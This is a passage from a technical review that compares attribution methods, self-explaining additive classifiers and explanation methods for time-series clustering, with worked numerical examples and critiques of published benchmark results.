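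Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) propose a new measure in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*. Their earlier work had found flaws in the deletion measure most often used for time series. It had also introduced to time series a comparison between replacing the most relevant parts first and replacing the least relevant parts first, with extra weight on the early replacements. This weighting suits a short highlight because the result of replacing half the series is weak evidence about a segment that covers 5% of it.

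Researchers can also look for agreement between tests, but similar tests are likely to share errors. For example, three deletion tests that replace segments with constant values could all favour a method because the model assigns flat series to one class. Agreement is more convincing if a highlight passes both a deletion test with realistic replacements and a localisation test on data without shortcuts. If the two tests disagree, either the highlight is wrong or the model relies on something other than the expected signal. Replacing the expected signal directly can help decide between these explanations.

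### Whether any method leads

Current studies use different tests, so their rankings are hard to combine. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) counted 52 evaluation measures in existing software and found only one that all three evaluation packages supported. Only two of the measures were designed specifically for time series. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), like *CoLaX*, measures localisation where the signal's position is known and uses occlusion otherwise.

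On the bird-outline series of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, RISE did best on all three measures. It runs the model on many randomly masked copies of a series and gives high scores to time points that tend to be unmasked when the output is high.

| Method | Similarity to the reference (1 is perfect) | Ability to separate relevant from random time points (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
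| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 |

T-SHAP calculates Shapley values for windows of the series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP failed partly because it treated every time point as a separate feature. Even RISE was far from the reference. The classifier was weak, with an F1 score of 0.63. The low score doesn't invalidate a reference taken from the model, but a more accurate classifier might use clearer patterns that some methods would find more easily.

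RISE did much worse on the black-and-white bird pictures from which these series were made. On the pictures, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores back from the output, tied for the highest similarity at 0.380. LIME had the lowest similarity but was the best at separating relevant from random pixels, scoring 0.932. The best method therefore depended on the type of data and, for the pictures, on the measure.

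Pandey and colleagues found more consistent results in their benchmark of event histories. Integrated gradients was among the most faithful methods throughout, as was Grad-SAM on the two transformers designed for recommendation, but they used only one kind of test. Arends and colleagues' comparison of ECG highlights is less reassuring. GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients produced nearly the same highlights (correlation 0.96), but correlations between different families of methods were all low.

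No method is consistently best across these studies. Gradient-based methods do well on event histories and on cumulative prediction difference, RISE does best on the bird outlines, and learned masks recover more of some planted signals. Before relying on a highlight, an analyst therefore has to test it on the same model and data, using replacement values that suit the series and a random ranking for comparison.

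## Classifiers built from segment contributions

Several research groups design classifiers whose score for each class is a sum of terms, one for each time point or segment. The highlight shows these terms, so it requires no separate attribution method or choice of replacement values. However, a term plotted at one place may depend on input values elsewhere in the series.

### A weight and a class score for every time point

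MILLET, which Early and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies multiple-instance learning to time series. In multiple-instance learning, a label belongs to a whole collection of items, and nobody labels the individual items. For MILLET, the collection is the series and the items are its time points. Rehman and Mondal (2026), in *SEA-Net*, build on MILLET and describe how it calculates a class score. A convolutional network computes a hidden vector for each of the *t* time points. One branch turns the vector at time point *j* into a weight *a*ⱼ between 0 and 1, and another turns it into a score *s*ⱼ,c for each class *c*. The model then averages the products:

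*y*_c = (1/*t*) Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ,c.

The highlight for class *c* shows the product *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ,c at each time point. TimeMIL, the classifier with a class token, also uses multiple-instance learning, but its highlight shows only the attention weights. Suppose the heartbeat classifier that relies on a recorder click had MILLET's structure.

| Part of the trace | Time points | Weight | Score for "premature" | Product | Contribution to the class score |
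|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder click | 15 | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 0.50 |
| QRS complex | 50 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Everything else | 295 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

A plot of the weights would highlight the QRS complex, while a plot of the products would highlight the click, which supplies nearly all of the score. The products can also be negative, so their plot can show evidence against a class. Because the weights don't have to sum to one, the model can give every time point a low weight when nothing in the series is relevant.

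Class activation maps have the same additive form, without the learned weight. The weight adds few parameters; Rehman and Mondal found that replacing MILLET's final step with plain averaging removes 1,041 of its roughly 424,000 parameters.

### What the sum guarantees

Each class's terms add up to its logit, the score before the softmax. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so a segment that adds 5 to every class's logit doesn't change the probabilities. It could still be the brightest segment in every class's highlight. Subtracting one class's terms from another's cancels this shared contribution.

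A segment's contribution also differs from how much the output would change if the segment were altered. In the example, the click contributes 0.50, but flattening it replaces its terms with those of a flat stretch, which might contribute 0.3 or −0.2 instead of zero.

The more serious problem is the network that computes the hidden vectors. Rehman and Mondal use filters with up to 23 weights, spaced further apart in each successive block of layers. They describe six blocks, which would give a receptive field of at least 2,069 time points. Their small model apparently has four blocks, which gives at least 661 time points, and their main test series are 1,008 time points long. One of their variants rescales every vector using the average over the whole series, so each vector depends on every time point.

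Like the recurrent network before attention in the earlier case, such a network could carry information about the click into the vectors at the QRS complex. The largest terms would then fall at the QRS complex, and all the terms would still add up exactly to the logit, but flattening the click would change the prediction. Deletion tests on the input are therefore still necessary with the additive design.

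### Averaging only the largest terms

Averaging over all time points can dilute a short signal. SEA-Net, Rehman and Mondal's smaller alternative to MILLET, therefore calculates a separate weight for each class and averages only the largest products. If it keeps the largest 10% in a series with 1,008 time points, it averages 101 products to get the class score. The highlight still shows all 1,008 time points, although the other 907 contribute nothing to the score. If someone removes one of the 101, the next largest product replaces it, so the score may hardly change.

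Rehman and Mondal tested the models on WebTraffic, an artificial dataset with ten classes and planted patterns. They measured localisation with NDCG@n, which compares the ranking of time points with the patterns' known positions and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | Runs | Accuracy | NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Net, 41,000 parameters | 3 | 0.931 | 0.765 |
| MILLET, same training as SEA-Net | 4 | 0.888 | 0.681 |
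| MILLET, original training recipe | 2 | 0.918 | 0.643 |
| ResNet with MILLET's final step | 1 | 0.772 | 0.554 |
| FCN (a plain convolutional network) with MILLET's final step | 1 | 0.742 | 0.533 |

The models in the last four rows all use the same additive final step, but their localisation scores range from 0.533 to 0.681. Exact addition therefore doesn't determine how closely a highlight matches the planted signal. Part of SEA-Net's advantage seems to come from averaging fewer terms. In single runs, keeping 10% of the products instead of all of them raised NDCG@n from 0.722 to 0.755.

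These results come from a competing team that also used WebTraffic to design its own model. SEA-Net's advantage in accuracy is less certain than its advantage in localisation, because MILLET's published accuracy is 0.924 and SEA-Net's varied by 0.032 between runs. On 85 real datasets, the small SEA-Net had an average accuracy of 0.810. MILLET averaged 0.827 when Rehman and Mondal retrained it and 0.845 in its published results.

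They also found a problem with deletion tests that measure how far the logit falls. MILLET scored 12.060 on such a test with its original, longer training and 2.457 with the shorter training, yet its localisation was slightly worse with the longer training. Longer training tends to produce larger logits, which have further to fall, so the scores are not comparable between models with different training.

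### TimeSliver, step by step

*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) avoids the large receptive field by using a single convolution. The model slides a window of *m* time points along the series, one step at a time, so a series of length *L* has *L* − *m* + 1 windows. The convolution turns window *k* into a hidden vector whose entries, *Q*ₖⱼ, are called latent features.

Separately, the model sorts each value of each variable into one of *n* bins, such as "low" and "high". It then records the share *Z*ₖᵢ of values in window *k* that fall into bin *i*. The next step combines the two descriptions:

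*P* = *Z*ᵀ*Q*, or *P*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *Z*ₖᵢ*Q*ₖⱼ.

Each entry of *P* therefore sums over all windows, and its size doesn't depend on the length of the series. A linear layer with weights *w*ᵢⱼ produces the logit, which one can rearrange into a sum over windows:

*y*_c = Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*P*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ [Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*Z*ₖᵢ*Q*ₖⱼ].

The bracket is the exact contribution of window *k*, but the published highlights show slightly different scores. For each entry of *P*, the program separates the products that raise the logit from those that lower it. It divides the products in each group by the largest one, multiplies by the absolute value of *w*ᵢⱼ, and sums the results into a positive and a negative score for each window.

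As an example, suppose a series has four values (low, low, high, high), with windows of two time points and one latent feature. The weights are −0.5 for "low" and 2 for "high".

| Window | Share low | Share high | Latent feature | Exact contribution | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Low, high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
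| High, high | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The exact contributions add up to the logit, 0.5. The positive scores minus the negative scores add up to −0.75, which has the wrong sign. Without the division by the largest member, a segment's positive score minus its negative score would equal its exact contribution.

An ablation suggests why the researchers prefer the altered scores. They measured how well the scores locate the planted signal by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), where 1 is perfect. Leaving out the division lowered the AUPRC by at most 0.03 on four artificial datasets, but leaving out the separation by sign lowered it from 0.97 to 0.75 on one dataset and from 0.94 to 0.70 on another. The scores that best locate the signal therefore do not add up to the logit.

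### What local terms allow and prevent

TimeSliver's windows are 1 to 10 time points long in these experiments, so changing one value affects only a few neighbouring terms. This makes its highlights much easier to interpret than MILLET's. Removing one of the two abnormal beats discussed earlier would lower the logit by the same amount whether or not the other was present. Occlusion scores and Shapley values for the logit would therefore match if both methods used the same replacement values.

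The restriction also limits what the model can learn. A sum of local terms can't represent a rule such as "the two ends of the series have the same sign", because the effect of each end depends on the other. Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues tested TimeSliver on a rule of this type, with labels based on products of values from opposite ends. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.76, close to the best model's 0.77, and they conclude that it captures distant interactions.

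But each series in this test is a regular wave with added noise. If the noise is weak, a few values in the middle largely determine how the two ends match, so a model could predict the label from those values alone. The result is therefore weak evidence that TimeSliver combines distant segments.

A local term may also be hard to understand. The bin shares are easy to read, since anyone can check that three-quarters of a window's values are high, but the latent features are outputs of learned filters and may not match any named pattern. A cardiologist could see that a window adds 3 to the logit for an abnormal beat without knowing what the filter detected there.

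### How TimeSliver compares with other methods

TimeSliver's developers ran all of its published comparisons. They first used artificial series with known signals. In FreqSum, a series' label depends on whether the frequencies of two planted waves add up to more than a threshold. The SeqComb datasets, one univariate and one multivariate, contain planted rising and falling segments, and LowVar contains a planted segment with unusually little variation. TimeX++ learns an explanation that keeps only the information needed for the prediction.

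| Method | FreqSum | SeqComb, univariate | SeqComb, multivariate | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Attention tracing | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| TimeX++ | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

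Attention tracing did no better than random scores, although the transformer it explained classified at least 95% of the series correctly. Weighting attention by gradients, as Grad-SAM does, helped considerably. TimeSliver has a large lead, but the attention methods explained a transformer, most of the others explained a convolutional network, and TimeSliver explained its own predictions. Some methods may have scored lower because their networks used only part of the planted signal. Applying integrated gradients to TimeSliver would separate the effect of the model from that of the highlighting method. FreqSum's labelling rule is also a sum over segments, which suits an additive classifier.

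Another of their experiments shows that an additive design isn't enough for good localisation. They replaced the bin shares with a projection of the raw values but kept the sum over windows. On FreqSum, accuracy barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.91, but AUPRC fell from 0.94 to 0.66.

On real data, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring time points and retrained four types of network on them. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of time points kept, from 0 to 20%, so perfect accuracy throughout would give an area of 20.

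| Method | Animal sounds | Brain activity during sleep | Engine noise (FordA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.06 | 9.33 | 8.89 |
| Attention tracing | 9.75 | 9.28 | 9.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.34 | 14.24 | 14.76 |
| TimeX++ | 11.20 | 11.84 | 13.83 |
| TimeSliver | 11.35 | 14.52 | 14.99 |

TimeSliver came first on all three datasets, but only 1% to 2% ahead of the next method. The paper's headline improvement of 11% is the average of gains of about 18% on the four artificial datasets and 2% on the three real ones. Like other tests that retrain networks, this one is weak evidence of what TimeSliver itself relied on.

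If the negative scores are accurate, masking the 2% of time points with the most negative scores should raise the logit of the predicted class. On the sleep data, this raised the logit by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients, but the standard deviations were 0.22 and 0.17. On the other two datasets, no method produced a clear rise.

The paper reports that TimeSliver's accuracy is within 2% of the best baselines across 26 multivariate datasets from the UEA archive, a standard collection. Its mean accuracy of 75.6% was the highest in the main comparison, ahead of InceptionTime at 74.3%. It trailed by more in some fields, such as audio, where it averaged 55.2% and the best method averaged 63.3%. On the sleep data used to test the highlights, it reached 72%, compared with 78% for the convolutional network.

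### Contributions that depend on other segments

*AnchorMoE* also describes a classifier with an exact sum, but its terms are less independent. The model cuts a series into patches and sends each patch to a few of several small networks, called experts. The experts produce logits *ℓ*ₚ,c for patch *p*, along with a reliability score *r*ₚ. The final logit is

*y*_c = Σₚ *π*ₚ*ℓ*ₚ,c, where *π*ₚ = *r*ₚ / Σᵢ *r*ᵢ.

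Suppose patch A has a reliability of 0.6 and a logit of 1, and patch B has a reliability of 0.2 and a logit of 4. Their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so they contribute 0.75 and 1.00, for a total of 1.75. If flattening A lowers its reliability to zero, B's share rises to 1 and the total rises to 4, although A's positive contribution would suggest that the total should fall. Before passing the patches to the experts, the model also compares each one with the average of all patches, so changing A can alter B's logits too.

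AnchorMoE's developers compared its highlights with those of eight other methods and with random scores on seven real datasets. In a deletion test run in both directions, AnchorMoE had the largest difference between the two losses in accuracy on every dataset. On Heartbeat, for example, the difference was 0.431 for AnchorMoE and 0.347 for FIT. In the other test, which retrained a classifier on the top 20% of time steps, FIT or TimeX (the predecessor of TimeX++) matched or beat AnchorMoE on four of the seven datasets. On Heartbeat, FIT scored 0.777 and AnchorMoE scored 0.729.

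The developers also measured localisation on four artificial datasets.

| Dataset | Best other method (AUPRC) | AnchorMoE (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern and a weak offset | 0.353 (FIT) | 0.584 |
| Two patterns and a weak offset | 0.510 (FIT) | 0.643 |
| Two patterns and one distractor | 0.734 (integrated gradients) | 0.799 |
| Two patterns and three distractors | 0.657 (integrated gradients) | 0.746 |

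AnchorMoE led on all four datasets, but on the first, only 56% of its top-ranked patches belonged to the planted pattern, counting as many patches as the pattern contained. Removing the reliability scores made localisation much worse, although the remaining terms still formed an exact sum. The paper acknowledges that highlights can accurately reflect a model's reliance on background noise, and that adding up patch contributions limits how well the model captures interactions between patches.

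### When another model chooses the segments

Some classifiers highlight segments as part of the model but don't compute their output as a sum of segment contributions. Wang, Cheng and Suo (2025), in *A Self-Explainable Model of Long Time Series*, first train a separate reference model, a recurrent network with attention. Their classifier, EXCAP, places segment boundaries where the reference model's attention changes sharply. It marks a segment as important if the segment's average attention exceeds a threshold.

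EXCAP then encodes each segment, adds information about the frequencies in the whole series, and passes the result through a recurrent network with its own attention weights. No step expresses the output as a sum of segment contributions. A segment can therefore be highlighted because the reference model attended to it, even if EXCAP makes little use of it. An extra loss term reduces this risk somewhat by pushing EXCAP's representations of important and unimportant segments apart, but representations can differ without affecting the prediction.

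Wang and colleagues tested their model, EXCAP, by setting the 15% of inputs with the highest scores to zero. On a dataset of abnormal heart rhythms, this lowered its classification AUPRC by 52%. The next largest fall was 18%, with SHAP. They write that EXCAP had the largest falls on all four classification datasets, but on one of them, Wafer, the AUC fell by 16.6% with integrated gradients and 13.4% with EXCAP.

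From their description, each method seems to have masked inputs to its own model, so a large fall may partly mean that EXCAP performs badly when inputs are set to zero. They also report that masking EXCAP's high-scoring segments hurts its performance more than masking its low-scoring ones. This is better evidence that EXCAP relies on the highlighted segments, because both results come from the same model.

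## How segments are highlighted for clusters

The classifiers above learn from labels, so a highlight can explain the score for a known class. Clustering has no known classes, and its users usually want to know what the members of a group share and what separates them from other groups. Some highlights come from the model that formed the groups. Others come from a second model fitted afterwards and describe the clustering only if both models rely on the same segments.

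### From series to clusters

The best-known clustering algorithm, *k*-means, starts with *k* centres and assigns each series to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. On raw series, it compares the values at each time point, so two identical heartbeats look very different if one starts slightly later.

Deep clustering instead uses an encoder network to turn each series into a vector, called an embedding, and then clusters the embeddings. The encoder needs a training goal that requires no labels. A common choice is reconstruction, in which a second network, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the series from its embedding. Together, the two networks form an autoencoder. *LDTC* (2026) describes an early method of this kind for time series, which Madiraju and colleagues proposed in 2018 and which combines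 an autoencoder with a clustering layer.

*End-to-end deep representation learning for time series clustering* divides deep clustering methods into a network architecture, a pretext loss (the label-free training goal) and a clustering loss, which rewards embeddings that form groups. Its experiments cover 300 combinations of these. Both losses can affect which segments the encoder uses, so a segment highlighted from the encoder may matter little to the clustering.

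### Attention inside the encoder

Ienco and Interdonato (2020), in *Deep Multivariate Time Series Embedding Clustering via Attentive-Gated Autoencoder*, propose a method called DeTSEC. One recurrent network reads the series forwards and another reads it backwards, so each time point has two hidden vectors. An attention layer combines the forward vectors *h*ⱼ into one:

*v*ⱼ = tanh(*h*ⱼ*W* + *b*), *λ*ⱼ = exp(*v*ⱼ · *u*) / Σₘ exp(*v*ₘ · *u*), *h*_forw = Σⱼ *λ*ⱼ*h*ⱼ.

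Here *W*, *b* and *u* are learned, and *λ*ⱼ is the attention weight on time point *j*. The model combines the backward vectors in the same way. The embedding is

*z* = *g*(*h*_forw) ⊙ *h*_forw + *g*(*h*_back) ⊙ *h*_back,

where *g* is a gate that multiplies each entry by a factor between 0 and 1.

DeTSEC produces two attention curves for each series, and the gates determine how much each one contributes. If the gates multiply the forward vector by 0.1 and the backward vector by 0.9, a forward weight of 0.6 counts for 0.06 and a backward weight of 0.2 counts for 0.18. The smaller weight contributes more, which averaging the two curves would hide.

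Training has two stages. In the first, which lasts 50 passes through the data, the autoencoder learns only to reconstruct each series, once in the original order and once in reverse. No clusters exist yet, so the attention weights can only reflect what helps the decoders. A large burst of noise might receive a high weight because failing to reconstruct it would add a lot to the error, even if such bursts are equally common in every group. The last forward hidden vector might also receive a high weight because the network has processed the whole series by then.

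In the remaining 250 passes, the program runs *k*-means on the current embeddings before each pass and adds a third term to the loss:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖*c*(*i*) − *z*ᵢ‖²,

where *n* is the number of series and *c*(*i*) is the centre of the cluster that contains series *i*. The clusters can now influence the attention weights, but this term only pulls each embedding towards its own centre. Nothing in it pushes different centres apart. The encoder could even reduce it by attending to a segment that all the series share, because this would make all the embeddings more alike. Only the reconstruction terms work against that.

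A segment that all the series share can't affect which cluster a series is assigned to, however much attention the segment receives. In a simplified version of the model, each hidden vector is a single number, and there are no gates or backward network.

| Segment | Attention weight | Hidden value, cluster 1 | Hidden value, cluster 2 | Weighted value, cluster 1 | Weighted value, cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
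| A | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The embeddings are 0.7 in cluster 1 and 1.3 in cluster 2. The entire difference comes from segment B, but an attention highlight would mark segment A in both clusters.

Schlegel, Tavares and Seidl (2025) survey the field in *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data* and offer DeTSEC's attention weights as explanations. They write that the weights can identify the time points or sensors that contributed most to a series' embedding and cluster. They also suggest that a pattern with high attention in all members of a cluster can be presented as a distinguishing feature of that cluster. But they caution that attention "indicates correlation rather than causation", which conflicts with their claim that the weights can identify what contributed most.

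Segment A would pass the test for a distinguishing feature in both clusters, so the test needs at least to compare each cluster with the others. The weights also can't identify individual sensors, because DeTSEC assigns each weight to a whole time point.

Even a clear difference in attention curves between clusters would show only that attention correlates with cluster membership. The attention weights depend on the hidden vectors, so series with different shapes will usually have different attention curves. The curves could therefore differ between clusters even if replacing the attention weights with equal weights would leave the clusters unchanged.

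Ienco and Interdonato evaluated DeTSEC mainly by comparing its clusters with known classes, and it did best on five of six datasets. They also tested one version without the gate and another without the backward network, and no version was best in every case. Neither version replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones, so the results don't show how much the clusters depend on attention. Ienco and Interdonato (2023) later described the attention and gating as a way to produce "effective embeddings", a more modest purpose than explaining the clusters.

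### Attention tied to outcomes

*Learning of Cluster-based Feature Importance for Electronic Health Record Time-series* (Aguiar, Santos and colleagues, 2022) uses clusters to predict what will happen to hospital patients. Its model, CAMELOT, uses attention over both time and variables to show what matters for each cluster.

In conference slides by Aguiar and colleagues, a recurrent encoder with attention turns a patient's record into a vector. A small network then converts this vector into a probability for each cluster. The model draws one cluster according to these probabilities and predicts the outcome from that cluster's learned vector, so two patients with the same drawn cluster get the same prediction.

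CAMELOT predicts outcomes only through its clusters, so training rewards attention that helps separate patients with different outcomes. DeTSEC's loss does not reward this. CAMELOT's highlights also come from the model that assigns the clusters, not from a second model that might rely on something else.

The clusters also depend on the outcomes the model is trained to predict. If two groups of patients have very different temperature curves but the same outcomes, the model gains little by separating them. A highlight on falling blood pressure may therefore show what helps predict deterioration, not what would separate the patients if the outcomes were unknown.

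Any highlight should be shown with the cluster probabilities. If these are 0.55 and 0.45, the patient was almost as likely to be in the other cluster, and a highlight for the more likely one would not show this. Aguiar and colleagues report that CAMELOT beat other methods by at least 4% on two medical datasets. That supports the model, but its attention weights still need the same faithfulness tests as any other supervised model's.

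### A classifier trained on the cluster labels

Many clustering algorithms have no attention weights and produce no class scores. In *Interpretable Time Series Clustering Using Local Explanations*, Ozyegen, Prayogo and colleagues (2022) therefore train a classifier to predict the cluster labels and apply attribution methods to it. The highlighted segments describe this classifier, which is a surrogate for the clustering algorithm.

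The researchers clustered a week of electricity use for each of 336 households, the weekly sales of 2,660 store departments at Walmart, and the daily prices of 1,160 products at a grocery delivery company. They trained the classifiers on 70% of the series and tested them on the rest. The table shows results for a convolutional network, with and without 20 extra summary features such as the minimum and the autocorrelation.

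| Dataset | Clusters formed | Clusters kept | F1, series only | F1, series and summary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 20 | 15 | 0.732 | 0.782 |
| Product prices | 50 | 29 | 0.863 | 0.876 |
| Walmart sales | 20 | 20 | 0.811 | 0.829 |

The scores on unseen series measure how well the surrogate reproduces the clustering. They don't cover every cluster, because Ozyegen and colleagues removed clusters with fewer than four series. In the price data, this left 21 of the 50 clusters without an explanation.

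The clustering algorithms did not use the summary features, but these features helped the network predict the cluster labels. On the Walmart data, a surrogate built from decision trees relied strongly on entropy, a feature that *k*-means never calculated. A surrogate can therefore predict the right label in a different way from how the clustering algorithm assigned it.

A decision tree can reproduce every *k*-means label without relying on the same hours. For example, if every household in one cluster uses 2 kilowatts throughout the week and every household in the other uses 1, the tree can separate them using a single hour, such as 7 p.m. on Tuesday. A faithful highlight for the tree would mark only that hour, even though *k*-means compared all 168.

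If a household in the first cluster used 1 kilowatt at that hour, the tree would move it to the second cluster. *k*-means would keep it in the first, because its squared distance would be 1 from that cluster's centre and 167 from the other. The highlight therefore shows which hour the tree relies on, but misrepresents how *k*-means assigns households.

The segments highlighted in the price data can be roughly checked against the clustering rule. Ozyegen and colleagues clustered prices using a distance that depends on whether they move in the same direction, so the clusters should depend mainly on price changes and hardly at all on periods of stable prices. Grad-CAM and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based way of estimating Shapley values, both tended to highlight price changes.

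For one cluster, GradientSHAP gave very high importance to a single five-day window, while Grad-CAM marked many price changes. One change may have been enough for the network to recognise the cluster. If so, GradientSHAP would be more faithful to the network, even though Grad-CAM's highlight would match the clustering rule more closely.

The two methods disagreed strongly on the electricity and Walmart data. Ozyegen and colleagues prefer GradientSHAP because its highlights seem more logical and coherent, but this is a judgement of plausibility. They also took the highlights from the training series, where a surrogate can agree with the clustering much better than it does on new series.

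The first thing to check is whether a surrogate can predict the labels. Ozyegen and colleagues also used a dataset of simulated nuclear plant failures, which already had three classes and needed no clustering. Classifiers given only the raw series had average F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.31, about chance level, so any highlight on the raw series would have explained guesses.

### Mood diaries from 187 people

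In *Explaining Clustering of Ecological Momentary Assessment Data Through Temporal and Feature Attention*, Ntekouli, Spanakis and colleagues (2024) used attention models as surrogates. Their data came from 187 students at Dutch universities, who received eight questionnaires a day on their phones for 28 days, giving up to 224 time points per person. Each time point has 12 variables, such as positive affect, worry and craving.

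The researchers first divided the students into three clusters with a version of *k*-means that uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two series are. Their kernel allows for shifts and stretches in time. They then trained three models, each to distinguish one cluster from the other two. The models received the diaries and the cluster labels but no information about how the algorithm had assigned them.

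Each model has one attention branch for time points and another for variables. Ntekouli and colleagues use the column mean of the attention matrix to get one curve per person. They trained the models on the first 70% of each person's time points and tested them on the last 30%.

| Model | Correct on the first 70% | Correct on the last 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 144 of 187 | 100 of 187 |
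| Attention over time only | 159 of 187 | 100 of 187 |
| Attention over time and variables | 187 of 187 | 105 of 187 |

The paper describes these counts as averages over the three models. A model that always predicts "rest" misclassifies only the members of its own cluster. Each of the 187 people belongs to one cluster, so three such models would make 187 errors in total. They would average about 62 errors and 125 correct predictions each, whatever the sizes of the clusters. All three approaches did worse than this on the later data.

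Models that score below 125 may still have learned something useful. A model could find many members of its cluster but also wrongly include many other people, and the counts don't separate wrong inclusions from missed members. The description of the table doesn't support reading the counts as results of a choice among three clusters. Under that reading, 105 would be better than the 62 expected from random guessing, but the drop from 187 to 105 would be just as large.

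Ntekouli and colleagues take the better performance of their full model as a sign that its attention weights are informative. But a perfect score on the training data is weak evidence, because there are only 187 people, with about 1,800 training values each, and the model could have memorised individual diaries. Retraining it on randomly shuffled cluster labels would test this. If it still classified all 187 people correctly, the original score would not show whether the clusters have recognisable patterns.

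The drop could also have come from a change in the diaries. Someone who was anxious for the first three weeks might have felt much better in the last one, so the original label might no longer fit. Applying the original clustering to the later time points would help distinguish this from memorisation. Either way, the study gives little reason to expect the highlighted patterns to persist, because Ntekouli and colleagues analysed the weights only on the training data.

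For each cluster, the researchers correlated the attention weights with the variables. In one cluster, times with high negative affect, worry or impulsivity tended to receive less attention. In another, times with low positive and high negative affect received more. These correlations show which times received more or less attention, but not whether those times counted for or against membership of the cluster.

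The weights between variables are even harder to interpret as differences between clusters. "Enjoying social activities" and "in control" received high attention in all three clusters, though the amount varied. Like segment A in the earlier example, a variable that receives high attention in every cluster may not help much to distinguish them.

Ntekouli and colleagues also report that, for two of the clusters, the cluster's own model assigned lower average attention to members than to other people. They suggest that the models assign more attention to the majority class. But if each person's weights add up to one over 153 time points, everyone's average is 1/153. In that case, the difference must come from another step in the calculation, perhaps the treatment of missing questionnaires, and can't measure how much attention a person received overall.

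Ntekouli and colleagues question the clusters. Most members of one cluster had similarities of 0.10 to 0.30 with members of another, while similarity within a cluster reached only about 0.40. They think two clusters might fit better than three. They also warn that their method would still produce explanations for unreliable labels, but that those explanations would not be meaningful.

The highlighted times are still useful for forming hypotheses. If a model attends to times of low positive and high negative affect in one cluster, a researcher can check whether such times are more common in that cluster than in the others. This check uses the diaries and the cluster labels, so its result doesn't depend on whether the attention weights are faithful.

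The highlighted times can't show which part of a diary led the original algorithm to place a person in a cluster, because that algorithm compared whole diaries using the kernel and had no attention weights. One bad day might be enough for the classifier to classify someone, even if that day hardly changed how similar the person's diary was to anyone else's.

### Segments that define the clusters

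Some methods avoid the surrogate by clustering the series on the segments they contain. Schlegel and colleagues describe one such method, Constrained DTW-Preserving Shapelets, which El Amouri and colleagues published in 2023. DTW, or dynamic time warping, measures the distance between two series after stretching them in time to match. The method learns a set of shapelets and describes each series by how closely it matches each one. It chooses the shapelets so that distances between these descriptions stay close to the DTW distances between the series. *k*-means then clusters the descriptions.

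A companion method summarises each cluster with a small number of these shapelets, but the clustering uses all the shapelets. Suppose there are 50 shapelets, and two cluster centres differ by 2 on one and by 0.4 on each of the other 49. The first adds 4 to the squared distance between the centres, and the others add 7.84 in total. A summary that showed only the first would leave out about two-thirds of that distance.

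*k-Graph* (Boniol, Tiano and colleagues) builds a graph from segments of the time series. For a given segment length, it collects segments from all the series, reduces each to a point in two dimensions, and makes a node wherever many similar segments lie close together. An edge connects two nodes if a segment from one follows a segment from the other. Each series becomes a path through the graph, and *k*-means clusters the series mainly by how often they pass through each node and edge.

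The program repeats this for 30 segment lengths by default. It records how often each pair of series falls into the same cluster and derives the final clusters from these counts. To explain a cluster, it picks a node using two measures. Representativity is the share of the cluster's series that pass through the node, and exclusivity is the share of series passing through the node that belong to the cluster. If 38 of a cluster's 40 series pass through a node, along with 12 series from other clusters, the node's representativity is 0.95 and its exclusivity is 0.76.

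Boniol and colleagues give the following values for a dataset called CBF.

| Cluster | Typical pattern | Representativity | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rapid rise, slow fall | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Slow rise, rapid fall | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Flat stretch | 0.96 | 0.60 |

They interpret the first row to mean that a series belongs to cluster 1 "if and only if" it contains a segment similar to the node. This reading is too strong, because 22% of the series with such a segment belong to other clusters. They interpret the third row more cautiously, as a pattern that is typical of cluster 3 but also occurs elsewhere.

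The two measures can also show that a cluster has no distinctive segment. On the nuclear plant data, this time with four classes, every series in one cluster passes through its best node, but the node's exclusivity is only 0.33, as would be expected if all the series in three equally large clusters passed through it. Boniol and colleagues conclude that this cluster is characterised by the absence of distinctive patterns. Without the two numbers, a coloured segment would suggest that the cluster has one.

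The highlighted node describes the clustering more directly than a surrogate does, because the nodes were among the inputs to *k*-means. But the final clusters come from all 30 graphs, and the explanation shows only one. After the clustering, the program finds the highest exclusivity for each cluster in a graph and averages these values. It multiplies this average by the graph's agreement with the final clusters, then chooses the graph with the highest product. A graph with an agreement of 0.80 and an average exclusivity of 0.87 would be chosen over one with 0.95 and 0.72, although the second graph matches the clusters better.

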